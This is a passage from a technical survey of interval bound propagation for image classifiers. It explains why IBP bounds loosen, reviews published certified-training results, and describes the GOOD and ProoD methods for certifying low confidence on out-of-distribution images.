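Even a plain stack of affine layers and ReLUs can produce useless intervals. This is easiest to see in an untrained network, whose weights are random. A common method, Kaiming initialisation, draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. This variance keeps the typical size of the network's values steady from layer to layer.

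It does not keep the intervals steady. The radius of a unit's interval is

|w_1|·r_1 + … + |w_n|·r_n.

A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π). Here σ = √(2/n), so the average absolute weight is 2/√(πn). Adding up n such terms multiplies the average radius by

n · 2/√(πn) = 2√(n/π).

A ReLU then turns an interval from −r to r into one from 0 to r, which halves its width. Intervals that are not centred on zero also halve in width on average, because random weights make an interval and its mirror image equally likely, and the widths of their two outputs always average half the original width. For example, the interval from −2 to 4 becomes 0 to 4, and its mirror image, from −4 to 2, becomes 0 to 2. The output widths of 4 and 2 average 3, which is half the original width of 6.

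An affine layer followed by a ReLU therefore multiplies the average width by about √(n/π), which is 12.8 for n = 512. Five such layers multiply it by about 339,000, so a pixel radius of 0.01 grows to roughly 3,400. A logit difference of 17 is enough to round the confidence to 100%.

Shi and colleagues derive the same factor for Kaiming initialisation and also measure it, averaging over 100 random trials. For a unit with 576 inputs, as in a 3-by-3 convolution over 64 channels, the formula and the measurement both give 13.54. The uniform version of Xavier initialisation, which is also widely used, has a factor of √n/4. That is 6 for the same unit, but 45 for a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs.

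The proposed remedy is to start with smaller weights. A standard deviation of √(2π)/n makes the factor 1 for every n. For 576 inputs, the weights are 13.5 times smaller than under Kaiming initialisation. However, this shrinks the ordinary signal along with the intervals. Shrinking all logits lowers the certified confidence on OOD images, but it also lowers the confidence on familiar images, so it does not by itself help to separate the two.

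In experiments on CIFAR-10, the new initialisation helped only in combination with other changes. Shi and colleagues measured the verified error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong or that IBP cannot certify. With a radius of 8/255 and 160 passes through the training data, a seven-layer network with batch normalisation after every layer had a verified error of 67.0%. Adding only the initialisation gave 67.6%. Adding only two penalties early in training, one to discourage widening intervals and one to discourage an excess of ReLU units that output zero, gave 66.3%. Adding the initialisation and both penalties gave 65.6%.

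The second penalty addresses IBP training's tendency to switch units off, which arises because units that output zero throughout the ball add no looseness. A few inactive units do no harm, and inactivity on an OOD image may even be desirable, but a network with too many dead units can't separate its classes. Batch normalisation counteracts this by moving the intervals back towards zero. The verified error was 69.4% without batch normalisation and 69.2% with it only after convolutions.

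### Measuring tightness

Widening alone does not show that a bound is loose, since the true range of outputs may widen as well. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, separate the two with a ratio:

tightness = width of the true output range / width of the IBP interval.

A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a tightness of 0.001 means that its interval is a thousand times too wide.

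In the two-input network from section 2, the true range of f2 − f1 at ε = 0.1 is 0.1 to 0.5, a width of 0.4. The IBP interval is −0.1 to 0.7, a width of 0.8, so the tightness is 0.5. The IBP interval is wider because IBP ignores cancellation between paths. The input x1 contributes −1 through h1 and +1 through h2, which cancel in the real network, but IBP adds their absolute values. The input x2 contributes +1 through each of h1 and h2, so nothing cancels. Summed over the two inputs, the true total is 0 + 2 = 2 and the IBP total is 2 + 2 = 4.

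Cancellation also explains why the bounds are so loose for random networks. A sum of n terms with random signs typically grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. Mao and colleagues calculated the resulting tightness for a random network with one hidden layer of n units. For large n, it is about √(π/(2n)) without activation functions and √(π/n) with ReLUs. With 512 hidden units and ReLUs, it is 0.078, the inverse of the widening factor of 12.8. So for a very small ball, the true range hardly widens on average between the hidden layer and the output, and nearly all of the interval's widening at that step is looseness.

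Tightness falls much faster with depth. Mao and colleagues proved that in random networks without activation functions, it falls at least exponentially with the number of layers. With 500 units in every hidden layer, tightness is below 0.0002 at six layers. They also point out that rescaling the weights, as Shi and colleagues do, doesn't change tightness, because it scales the true range and the IBP interval equally.

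For IBP to be exact, all the paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. A network can satisfy this with some negative weights, but the condition is severe. The combined effect of two affine layers with d inputs and d outputs is a d × d matrix whose entries measure how strongly each input affects each output. Mao and colleagues showed that if none of the weights or entries is zero, the signs of one row and one column determine all the others. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs are free. This restriction greatly reduces the range of functions a network can represent, which is a plausible reason why networks with tight bounds are less accurate.

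### What training for tight bounds costs

Training on IBP bounds raises tightness, in some cases almost to 1. Mao and colleagues compared several training methods on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. PGD training uses images altered by an attack, without any bounds. IBP-R adds a mild penalty based on interval bounds to PGD training. SABR searches for an adversarial image and passes only a small box around it through the network, while IBP training passes the whole ball. In the table below, certified accuracy is the share of test images proven to be classified correctly under every change within the radius.

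| Training | Radius | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not reported |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

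At both radii, accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, full IBP training costs 18 percentage points of accuracy compared with PGD training.

At that radius the tightest network also has the lowest certified accuracy. The proofs in this table come from a verifier that uses more precise bounds than IBP and splits a problem into cases until it finds a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Such a verifier can find proofs for a network on which IBP gives intervals thirty times too wide. A user who wants to certify with IBP alone, which takes little compute, needs a tighter network and has to accept more of the loss in accuracy.

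For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measure tightness locally, by comparing how fast the true output range and the IBP interval grow as a very small ball around one input expands. On a small digit classifier, this approximation was within 0.5% of the exact value at radii up to the one used in training. Because the measure is local, a network's bounds may be tight around CIFAR-10 photographs but loose around an image of a chimpanzee, so training for OOD certificates has to tighten the bounds around OOD images as well.

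Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though more layers should have made those images easier to fit. Each layer also loosens the bounds, so training has to restrict the weights of a deeper network more strongly. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width kept improving the result, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

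The benefit of width was small on test images. Doubling the width raised the certified accuracy of IBP training at 2/255 from 55.9% to 56.2%, and that of IBP-R from 60.9% to 62.0%. At 8/255, the certified accuracy of IBP training fell from 34.2% to 34.0%, although Mao and colleagues write that width helped in all settings.

Narrow layers in the middle of a network are a particular problem. Suppose the data have thousands of coordinates but vary in only 100 directions. A layer with 100 units can store every data point perfectly, and the next layer can restore it. But if the directions are randomly oriented, a formula by Mao and colleagues implies that IBP makes a box about 64 times wider as it passes through these two layers. Even the tightest possible box around the restored points would be about 8 times wider than the original.

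### The largest certified networks

IBP works on architectures more complex than a plain stack of convolutions, but these brought no advantage in experiments by Shi and colleagues. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network called CNN-7 and two networks with residual connections, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt, and certified all three with IBP alone. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average verified error was 65.6% for CNN-7, 65.9% for Wide-ResNet and 66.9% for ResNeXt. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, ResNeXt did about three points worse than CNN-7.

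CNN-7 has remained the standard network for this research. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used it to compare training methods after tuning each with the same automated search. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, extended the experiments to ImageNet64, a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. His method, CC-Dist, trains a network on a mixture of attacks and IBP bounds while making its last hidden layer resemble that of a teacher network trained only against attacks.

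The table shows some of the strongest results. MTL-IBP is a training method that adds a loss computed from IBP bounds to a loss computed from attacks.

| Dataset and radius | Source and training | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Proof by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | case-splitting |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | De Palma, CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.4% | case-splitting |
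| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Shi and colleagues, IBP | 48.9% | 35.0% | IBP alone |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, IBP | 51.0% | 35.4% | case-splitting |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Shi and colleagues, IBP | 25.7% | 17.6% | IBP alone |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% | case-splitting |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | De Palma, CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% | case-splitting |

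The newer training methods have brought real gains at small radii, but at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy has risen by less than half a percentage point since 2021. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. The published figures are probably also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method they compared did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

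A network can resist attacks and still be hard to verify. One of De Palma's teacher networks classified 88.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 73.3% under a strong set of attacks at 2/255, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The verifier certified 64.4% of the same images for CC-Dist's network, which was less accurate and less robust to the attacks.

The strongest networks in the table are not necessarily the best when compute for verification is limited. Kaulen and colleagues retrained several published configurations and checked them with CROWN, which follows linear bounds through the network without splitting cases. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN certified 53.2% of images for the network trained with plain IBP but only 46.3% for the one trained with SABR. With case-splitting, SABR's published figure is 62.8%, well ahead of plain IBP, but verifying the selected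 SABR networks this way took 1,585 hours for this one dataset and radius. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that future work aim for networks that take little compute to verify.

The training method still makes a large difference among networks certified with IBP alone. Nurlanov and colleagues adapt the training radius to each image, so that images the network can't yet be certified on at a large radius don't make it overly conservative. At 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, their average certified radius was 18% of the largest radius they considered, compared with 9% for the method of Shi and colleagues.

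These percentages do not translate directly into certified confidence on OOD inputs. Certified accuracy requires the correct class to score higher than every other class throughout the ball around an in-distribution image, whereas certified low confidence requires that no class score far above the others anywhere in the ball around an OOD image. The second requirement is easier to meet if the network responds only weakly to OOD images, but it is difficult to get such a weak response from a network that still recognises its own classes.

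## Training one classifier for certified low confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues obtain this weak response by adding the IBP bound to the training loss. Each training step for their classifier, GOOD, uses 128 in-distribution images and 128 images from the training out-distribution. The in-distribution images contribute the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. For each OOD image, IBP bounds all the logit differences in a ball of radius ε, and the loss includes a penalty on the largest of these bounds:

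total loss = average cross-entropy on in-distribution images + κ · average penalty on OOD images.

The constant κ weights the penalty. Outlier exposure uses a loss of the same form, but its penalty depends only on the network's output for the OOD image itself.

### From the certified bound to a usable penalty

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that using the logarithm of the certified confidence from section 2 directly as the penalty causes numerical problems, especially early in training, when the bounds U_kl are very large. If U_kl is 1,000, a computer rounds e^(−U_kl) to zero. The only term left in the denominator is the one for l = k, which always equals 1. The certified confidence is then 100%, and small changes to the weights do not affect it, so the gradient is zero.

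They therefore use a looser bound. Let a be the largest of all the U_kl. Each of the K terms in the denominator is at least e^(−a), so their sum is at least K·e^(−a), and

certified confidence ≤ e^a / K.

With ten classes, this bound exceeds 100% when a is above 2.3, so it would make a poor certificate. But it keeps falling as a falls, which is enough for training. Since U_kk = 0, a is never negative. It reaches zero when the logits are equal throughout the ball, which also minimizes the tighter bound.

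Using a itself as the penalty would create a different problem. A ten-class classifier that always gives every class the same probability has a cross-entropy of log 10, or 2.3, while a can be several orders of magnitude larger. GOOD's penalty reduces this imbalance with a logarithm:

penalty = log(a²/2 + 1).

The table shows its value and its slope, which is a/(a²/2 + 1). The last column gives the highest certified confidence possible for each a with ten classes, 1/(1 + 9e^(−a)).

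| a | Penalty | Slope | Certified confidence at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.1 | 0.002 | 100% |
| 100 | 8.5 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.20 | 99.96% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 23.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 10.9% |

When a is large, the penalty is close to 2·log a − log 2, so halving a lowers the penalty by about 1.4, whether a was 1,000 or 100. When a is small, the penalty is close to a²/2 and its slope is close to a. Training therefore pushes a down more strongly for an image with a = 1 than for one with a = 0.1, which helps make the bounds uniformly small.

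A reviewer of Bitterwolf and colleagues' paper called this combination of a square and a logarithm somewhat ad hoc. The case for it is mainly empirical, because removing the square, the logarithm or both made training less stable.

### Collapse and slow schedules

Even the damped penalty can ruin a classifier. A network that gives every input equal logits has no penalty and a cross-entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. A network that classifies perfectly but has a = 1,000 around every OOD image has a penalty of 13.1. With κ = 1, the accurate network has the lower total loss only if log(a²/2 + 1) is below log 10, so a must be below √18, or about 4.2.

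On SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10, adding the full penalty at once made the network predict equal probabilities for every input, and it never recovered. This was probably because many ReLU units had come to output zero for all inputs, so they received no gradient that could make them active again.

Bitterwolf and colleagues avoid this by increasing both ε and κ slowly. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, they also start from a classifier trained with CEDA, a method similar to outlier exposure that penalises the logarithm of the confidence on each OOD image. In the table below, MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and an epoch is one pass through the in-distribution training images.

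| Setting | MNIST | SVHN and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Final radius ε | 0.3 | 0.03 for SVHN, 0.01 for CIFAR-10 |
| Final penalty weight κ | 0.3 | 1 |
| Convolutional layers | 5 | 5 |
| Fully connected layers | 2 | 3 |
| Length of training | 420 epochs | 900 epochs |
| ε reaches its final value | epoch 130 | epoch 204 |
| κ reaches its final value | epoch 102 | epoch 298 |

The lower κ for MNIST is a concession to the large radius. Higher values made training unstable and didn't improve the results.

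The networks are wide, plain stacks of convolutions, fully connected layers and ReLUs, without normalisation or residual connections. The first fully connected layer of the larger network has 65,536 inputs, and under Kaiming initialisation the formula from section 3 gives it a widening factor of 144. The seven layers before the logits have a combined factor of more than a billion. GOOD does not start from random weights on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but the calculation suggests how large a can be before training has tightened the bounds.

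The training out-distribution consists of 50 million images from 80 Million Tiny Images. A CIFAR-10 classifier trains on 45 million OOD images over 900 epochs, so it sees most of them no more than once and has little chance to memorise individual outliers. The code page of Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein links to the trained models and to the CEDA models from which training started.

### Guarantees for house numbers and digits

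The method works best when the OOD images look clearly different from the in-distribution images. The table shows results for GOOD100, the version that applies the certified penalty to every OOD training image. The last column gives the average certified upper bound on the confidence, which cannot be lower than 10%.

| Classifier and OOD test images | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC | Average certified bound |
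|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ε = 0.03: CIFAR-100 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 16.7% |
| SVHN, ε = 0.03: CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 14.5% |
| SVHN, ε = 0.03: classrooms | 99.9 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 12.1% |
| SVHN, ε = 0.03: uniform noise | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 10.1% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3: grey CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 11.0% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3: uniform noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.0% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3: clothing | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.0 | 40.8% |

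None of these four test sets was part of the training out-distribution. For SVHN, the guaranteed AUC is within half a point of the adversarial AUC on all four, so the worst-case AUC is known to within half a point. Outlier exposure had an adversarial AUC of only 60.2 for SVHN against CIFAR-100, so GOOD's worst case there is provably better, even against stronger future attacks.

On SVHN, GOOD100 classified 96.3% of the house numbers correctly, compared with 95.5% for a network of the same design trained in the usual way. On MNIST, GOOD100 was 98.7% accurate and the usual network 99.4%, so GOOD100 made about twice as many errors.

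Some artificial images were harder than real photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the SVHN classifier on smooth noise, made by blurring random pixels and stretching the result to the full brightness range, and the guaranteed AUC was 73.5. They suggest this is because photographs of house numbers are similarly smooth. Handwritten letters are much harder still for the digit classifier, as section 7 explains.

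The guarantees weaken gradually beyond the training radius. At ε = 0.06, twice the radius used in training, the SVHN classifier still had a guaranteed AUC of 80.6 against CIFAR-100. At ε = 0.4, the MNIST classifier had a guaranteed AUC of 75.9 against grey CIFAR-10 images and 100 against uniform noise.

On SVHN, training at a radius much smaller than the test radius greatly reduced the guaranteed AUC. A classifier trained at ε = 0.01 had a guaranteed AUC of only 40.3 against CIFAR-100 when tested at 8/255 (about 0.031). Training at 8/255 raised this to 96.0 and lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 96.0%. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised the guaranteed AUC at 8/255 from 48.4 to 51.1 against classrooms but lowered it from 34.4 to 17.9 against house numbers.

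### Why accuracy survives

Training for certified robustness on in-distribution images usually lowers accuracy much more than GOOD does. Gowal and colleagues' IBP-trained classifiers reached 85.2% accuracy on SVHN at a radius of 0.01 and 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. GOOD reached 96.3% and 90.1% while training for larger radii.

The difference lies in where the bounds have to be tight. To certify the class of a dog photograph, a network needs narrow intervals in the same region of inputs where it has to distinguish dogs from cats, so the weight restrictions described in section 3 directly limit how well it can distinguish them. GOOD needs tight bounds only around OOD images, where the network does not have to distinguish classes and its output can be constant.

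A ReLU network can produce a constant output by switching units off. Suppose that around an OOD image, every unit in the last hidden layer has an entirely negative input interval, such as −3.5 to −0.5. These units then output zero everywhere in the ball, so the logits equal the output layer's biases. If these biases are equal, a is zero and the certified confidence is exactly 10%.

IBP might give the input to one of these units an interval from −4 to 10 around a photograph of a dog. It could then certify very little about the network's output near that photograph, but GOOD's loss doesn't penalise wide intervals around in-distribution images. The network can therefore use large weights and cancelling paths for these images, as an ordinary classifier does.

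Several observations fit this explanation. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the digit classifiers' predictions did not change at all around most OOD images. Around in-distribution images, they obtained useful IBP certificates only at very small radii. Meinke and colleagues tracked GOOD's confidence far away from CIFAR-100 images in random directions. In all the distant regions they examined, every unit in the last hidden layer was off and confidence stayed low.

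The accuracy figures therefore come with different guarantees. GOOD's 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes with no useful protection for the CIFAR-10 images themselves. A small change to a correctly classified image of a dog can still make the classifier label it a cat, or lower its confidence until the system rejects the image. Protecting against such changes still lowers accuracy.

### Training outliers that belong to known classes

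Switching units off works only if the network can distinguish the OOD images from its own classes. On CIFAR-10 this was partly impossible, because the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which contains many photographs of dogs, trucks and birds even with the CIFAR images excluded. The network had to have high confidence on the dogs in CIFAR-10 and certified low confidence on very similar dogs among the outliers. If it cannot distinguish the two groups, it can reduce the penalty only by lowering its confidence on both.

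This kind of contamination is hard to remove from such a collection. The dataset's creators had downloaded images automatically for more than 53,000 nouns, and nobody had checked the results by hand. The same procedure had also brought in derogatory labels and offensive images, and The Next Web (2020) reported that MIT withdrew the dataset for this reason. The creators said that manual inspection would not reliably fix the problem because the images were so numerous and so small. According to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*, they also said that the dataset would not go back online.

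GOOD deals with the overlap by certifying only the easier OOD images. In each batch, training ranks the 128 OOD images by their certified penalty. GOOD80 applies this penalty to the 102 images with the lowest values, which is 80% of the batch rounded down. For the other 26 images it sets ε to zero, so a is the largest logit difference at the image itself. Training still penalizes high confidence on these images, but not on every small change to them.

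The ranking needs no labels because it uses the current network's bounds. Near the end of training a CIFAR-10 classifier with a share of 60%, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the harder group included images of objects from CIFAR-10 classes as well as other images.

The share of certified images controls a trade-off between the ordinary and the guaranteed AUC. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01:

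| Model | Accuracy | AUC, house numbers | Guaranteed AUC, house numbers | AUC, classrooms | Guaranteed AUC, classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD0 | 89.8% | 97.0 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| GOOD40 | 89.5% | 95.4 | 24.9 | 96.0 | 27.4 |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 94.0 | 38.0 | 93.3 | 55.2 |
| GOOD95 | 90.4% | 90.2 | 43.3 | 88.3 | 60.3 |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 75.5 | 56.9 | 75.2 | 61.0 |

Certifying the last 5% of each batch lowers the ordinary AUC especially sharply. Between GOOD95 and GOOD100, it falls by about 15 points on house numbers and 13 on classrooms. GOOD100 separates unaltered house numbers from CIFAR-10 less well than a classifier with no OOD training, which has an AUC of 87.7. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD80 the best compromise, and the chimpanzee certificate in section 1 is for that model.

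Accuracy hardly changes across the table because it depends only on which logit is largest, but the gaps between the logits shrink. Average confidence on CIFAR-10 test images was 81.0% for GOOD0, 64.1% for GOOD80 and 53.1% for GOOD95. A user who changes the certified share therefore has to set a new rejection threshold. On SVHN, guaranteed and ordinary AUC did not conflict: going from GOOD20 to GOOD100 raised the guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-100 from 24.4 to 97.3, while the ordinary AUC stayed above 99.

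GOOD80's guaranteed AUC of 38.0 against house numbers mostly reflects a real weakness in the model, since the attack by Bitterwolf and colleagues brought the AUC down to 41.4. Meinke and colleagues later attacked the released GOOD80 model with different methods and reached only 67.4, which would make the bound seem loose by almost 30 points. The earlier attack probably did better because it also started from adversarial images found on other models.

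Meinke and colleagues also retrained GOOD with OpenImages, a photo collection they chose to replace the withdrawn dataset. The new GOOD80 had a guaranteed AUC of 43.4 on house numbers, so the method does not depend on Tiny Images, though GOOD80's accuracy was lower, at 87.4%. GOOD100 again separated unaltered images poorly, with an AUC of 62.6 on house numbers. Like Tiny Images, OpenImages shows everyday objects, so it may well have the same overlap with CIFAR-10.

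### Where the recipe breaks down

Meinke and colleagues also tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, using the published code and the CIFAR-10 settings. The resulting models stayed below 25% accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet18 reached 77.4%. The models did better than the 1% expected from random guessing among 100 classes, but were too inaccurate to use.

There are several plausible reasons. The penalty depends on the largest difference between any two logits, and 100 classes have 9,900 ordered pairs of different classes, compared with 90 for ten classes. A hundred classes also cover many more of the everyday objects that appear among the training outliers. Finally, the network needs more varied features to tell its classes apart, and all of them have to be inactive on OOD images. The experiment doesn't show which of these reasons matters most.

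It also does not prove that GOOD cannot work on CIFAR-100, because Meinke and colleagues did not tune its settings for that dataset. But the need for tuning is a drawback. A reviewer of Bitterwolf and colleagues' paper had already objected that GOOD's many settings would make it hard to apply to a real problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose their settings partly to make training reliably stable, but Meinke and colleagues report that training still sometimes fails.

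The comparison of accuracies also leaves out the accuracy lost by using this architecture. On CIFAR-10, GOOD80 matches the 90.1% accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, but the ordinary ResNet18 of Meinke and colleagues reached 95.0%, so GOOD80 makes about twice as many errors as that network. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers*, a dissertation on these methods, likewise concludes that the approach heavily restricts the architecture and therefore the achievable accuracy.

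A deeper network did not remove this limit. During peer review, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network and obtained similar but somewhat worse guarantees. They thought a poor schedule or initialisation might be responsible, but the meta-reviewer still asked them to state the difficulty with deeper models clearly as a limitation.

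## Adding a small certified detector to an ordinary classifier

GOOD's architecture limits its accuracy because a single network must both separate the classes and have tight interval bounds around OOD images. ProoD, the detector of Meinke and colleagues, uses two networks. An ordinary classifier of any design chooses the class. A much smaller network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image is in-distribution. IBP runs only through the discriminator.

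### Mixing the classifier with a uniform guess

Let q(x) be the discriminator's estimate that x is in-distribution, and let c_k(x) be the classifier's probability for class k. If x is in-distribution, ProoD uses the classifier's probabilities. If x is OOD, it belongs to none of the K classes, so each class gets 1/K. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

p_k(x) = q(x) · c_k(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K.

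Suppose a ten-class classifier is 95% confident that an image shows a dog. If the discriminator gives q = 90%, the final confidence is 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1/10 = 86.5%. If it gives q = 10%, the final confidence is 18.5%.

For any one image, the formula multiplies all the classifier's probabilities by the same positive number and adds the same amount to each. This leaves their order unchanged, so ProoD predicts the same class as the classifier alone.

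The bound on the confidence follows in two steps. No probability c_k exceeds 1, so

p_k(x) ≤ q(x) + (1 − q(x))/K = (K−1)/K · q(x) + 1/K.

The right-hand side grows with q, so its maximum over a ball occurs where q is largest:

confidence anywhere in the ball ≤ (K−1)/K · (largest q in the ball) + 1/K.

The discriminator's raw output is a single logit g, and q = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). IBP gives an upper bound ḡ on this logit, which yields an upper bound on q. GOOD has to bound K² logit differences, but ProoD needs only ḡ, however many classes there are.

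The bound does not depend on the classifier because it assumes that an attacker can make the classifier 100% confident in some class. The certificate therefore holds for any classifier, including one that nobody could certify. For ordinary classifiers, this assumption loosens the bound only slightly, because attacks push their confidence close to 100% in practice.

### A discriminator with negative output weights

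The discriminator's training loss treats the two kinds of images differently:

average of log(1 + e^(−g(x))) over in-distribution images + average of log(1 + e^(ḡ(z))) over OOD images.

Training raises the logit at each in-distribution image x and lowers the IBP upper bound on the logit over the whole ball around each OOD image z. As with GOOD, the intervals need to be tight only around OOD images.

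This loss avoids the vanishing gradient that led Bitterwolf and colleagues to design a special penalty for GOOD. If ḡ is 1,000, the loss is about 1,000 and its slope is almost 1, so training can still reduce the bound. Meinke and colleagues nevertheless increase ε and the weight of the OOD term gradually over the first 300 of 1,000 epochs to avoid very large losses. They report that training was very stable and that 100 epochs would have been enough on the CIFAR datasets.

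They also force every weight in the discriminator's output layer to be negative, by writing it as −e^s and training s. The units in the last hidden layer are ReLUs, so their outputs are never negative, and an active unit can only lower the logit g. When all these units are off, g reaches its maximum, which is the output layer's bias. This bias starts at 3. If it started at 0, the discriminator could not initially give any image a q above 50%.

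GOOD can certify low confidence around an OOD image by making hidden units inactive there, but ProoD's discriminator needs some of them to stay active. The IBP upper bound on g uses the lower end of each hidden unit's interval because the output weights are negative, so a unit lowers the bound only if it is active for every image in the ball around the OOD image.

Take a discriminator with a bias of 3 and two hidden units, whose output weights are −1 and −2. If IBP gives these units the intervals 1 to 4 and 1.5 to 3 around an OOD image, then

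ḡ = 3 − 1·1 − 2·1.5 = −1.

The largest possible q is 1/(1 + e), or 26.9%. With ten classes, the certified confidence is 0.9 · 0.269 + 0.1, or about 34%.

### Training the classifier with the discriminator fixed

After training the discriminator, Meinke and colleagues freeze it and train the classifier, a procedure they call semi-joint training. They use the outlier exposure loss, but compute it on the mixed probabilities p_k instead of the classifier's own. Because the discriminator is frozen, this step cannot weaken its certificates.

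One can also train the classifier separately, with ordinary outlier exposure, and combine it with the discriminator afterwards. This suits a system that is already in use and too expensive to retrain. The table compares the two versions at a radius of 0.01. Restricted ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs of nine types of animals.

| Classifier's task and OOD test images | Guaranteed AUC, separate | Guaranteed AUC, semi-joint |
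|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: house numbers | 51.8 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10: classrooms | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| CIFAR-100: house numbers | 19.5 | 19.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet: aircraft | 59.7 | 67.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet: cars | 57.9 | 65.7 |

Both versions use the same discriminator, so they have the same certified bound for every OOD image, and the whole improvement must come from higher confidence on in-distribution images. A plausible reason is that mixing limits the penalty on OOD images. If q is 50% and there are ten classes, every class has a final probability of at least 5%, so the penalty on an OOD image is always between 2.30 and 2.76. In ordinary outlier exposure the penalty has no upper limit, which pushes the classifier harder toward low confidence in general.

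The discriminator can also be added to a classifier that resists attacks on in-distribution images. Meinke and colleagues added theirs to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 87.35% accuracy. With images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution inputs, the AUC rose from 90.0 to 90.4 and the adversarial AUC from 84.0 to 84.5. The guaranteed AUC was only 17.9, but this bound is probably very loose. It assumes that an attacker can make the classifier fully confident, and this classifier was trained to prevent that kind of manipulation.

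### What the bias shift buys

The discriminator's loss gives equal weight to in-distribution and OOD images, as if half of all inputs were OOD, which is a larger share than most systems will receive. The discriminator therefore tends to give low values of q, which improves the guarantees but worsens detection on unaltered images. ProoD corrects for this by adding a constant Δ to the bias of the discriminator's output layer before training the classifier.

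For a perfect discriminator, e^g is the odds that an input is in-distribution. Adding the shift Δ to g multiplies these odds by e^Δ, which is correct if in-distribution inputs are e^Δ times as common, relative to OOD inputs, as training assumed. A shift of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1, or 4.7% OOD inputs.

The table shows the effect of several shifts on the OOD image above, which had a certified logit of −1, in a ten-class task. The last column shows the final confidence for a dog photo with a discriminator logit of 1 and a classifier confidence of 90%.

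| Δ | Implied share of OOD inputs | Certified bound, OOD image | Confidence, dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 34.2% | 68.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 55.0% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 75.8% | 86.2% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 98.4% | 89.8% |

Without a shift, the dog's confidence is far above the certified bound of 34%. At Δ = 3, the bound rises to 89% and exceeds the dog's confidence, so this pair no longer counts towards the guaranteed AUC. With this shift, the bound is below 50% only if the original logit is below −3.2.

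In return, the shift lets the classifier correct the discriminator's mistakes on unaltered images. Suppose the discriminator wrongly gives a dog a logit of −3 and an OOD image a logit of 2, while the classifier gives them appropriate confidences of 90% and 15%. Without a shift, the final confidence is 13.8% for the dog and 14.4% for the OOD image, so the OOD image ranks higher. With Δ = 3, the confidences are 50% for the dog and 15% for the OOD image.

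Such mistakes are common because the discriminator is a poor detector by itself. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, it has an AUC of 72.6 on unaltered images and a guaranteed AUC of 65.6. The complete ProoD model with Δ = 3 raises the AUC to 98.3 but lowers the guaranteed AUC to 53.3. Outlier exposure alone reaches an AUC of 97.3 but provides no guarantee.

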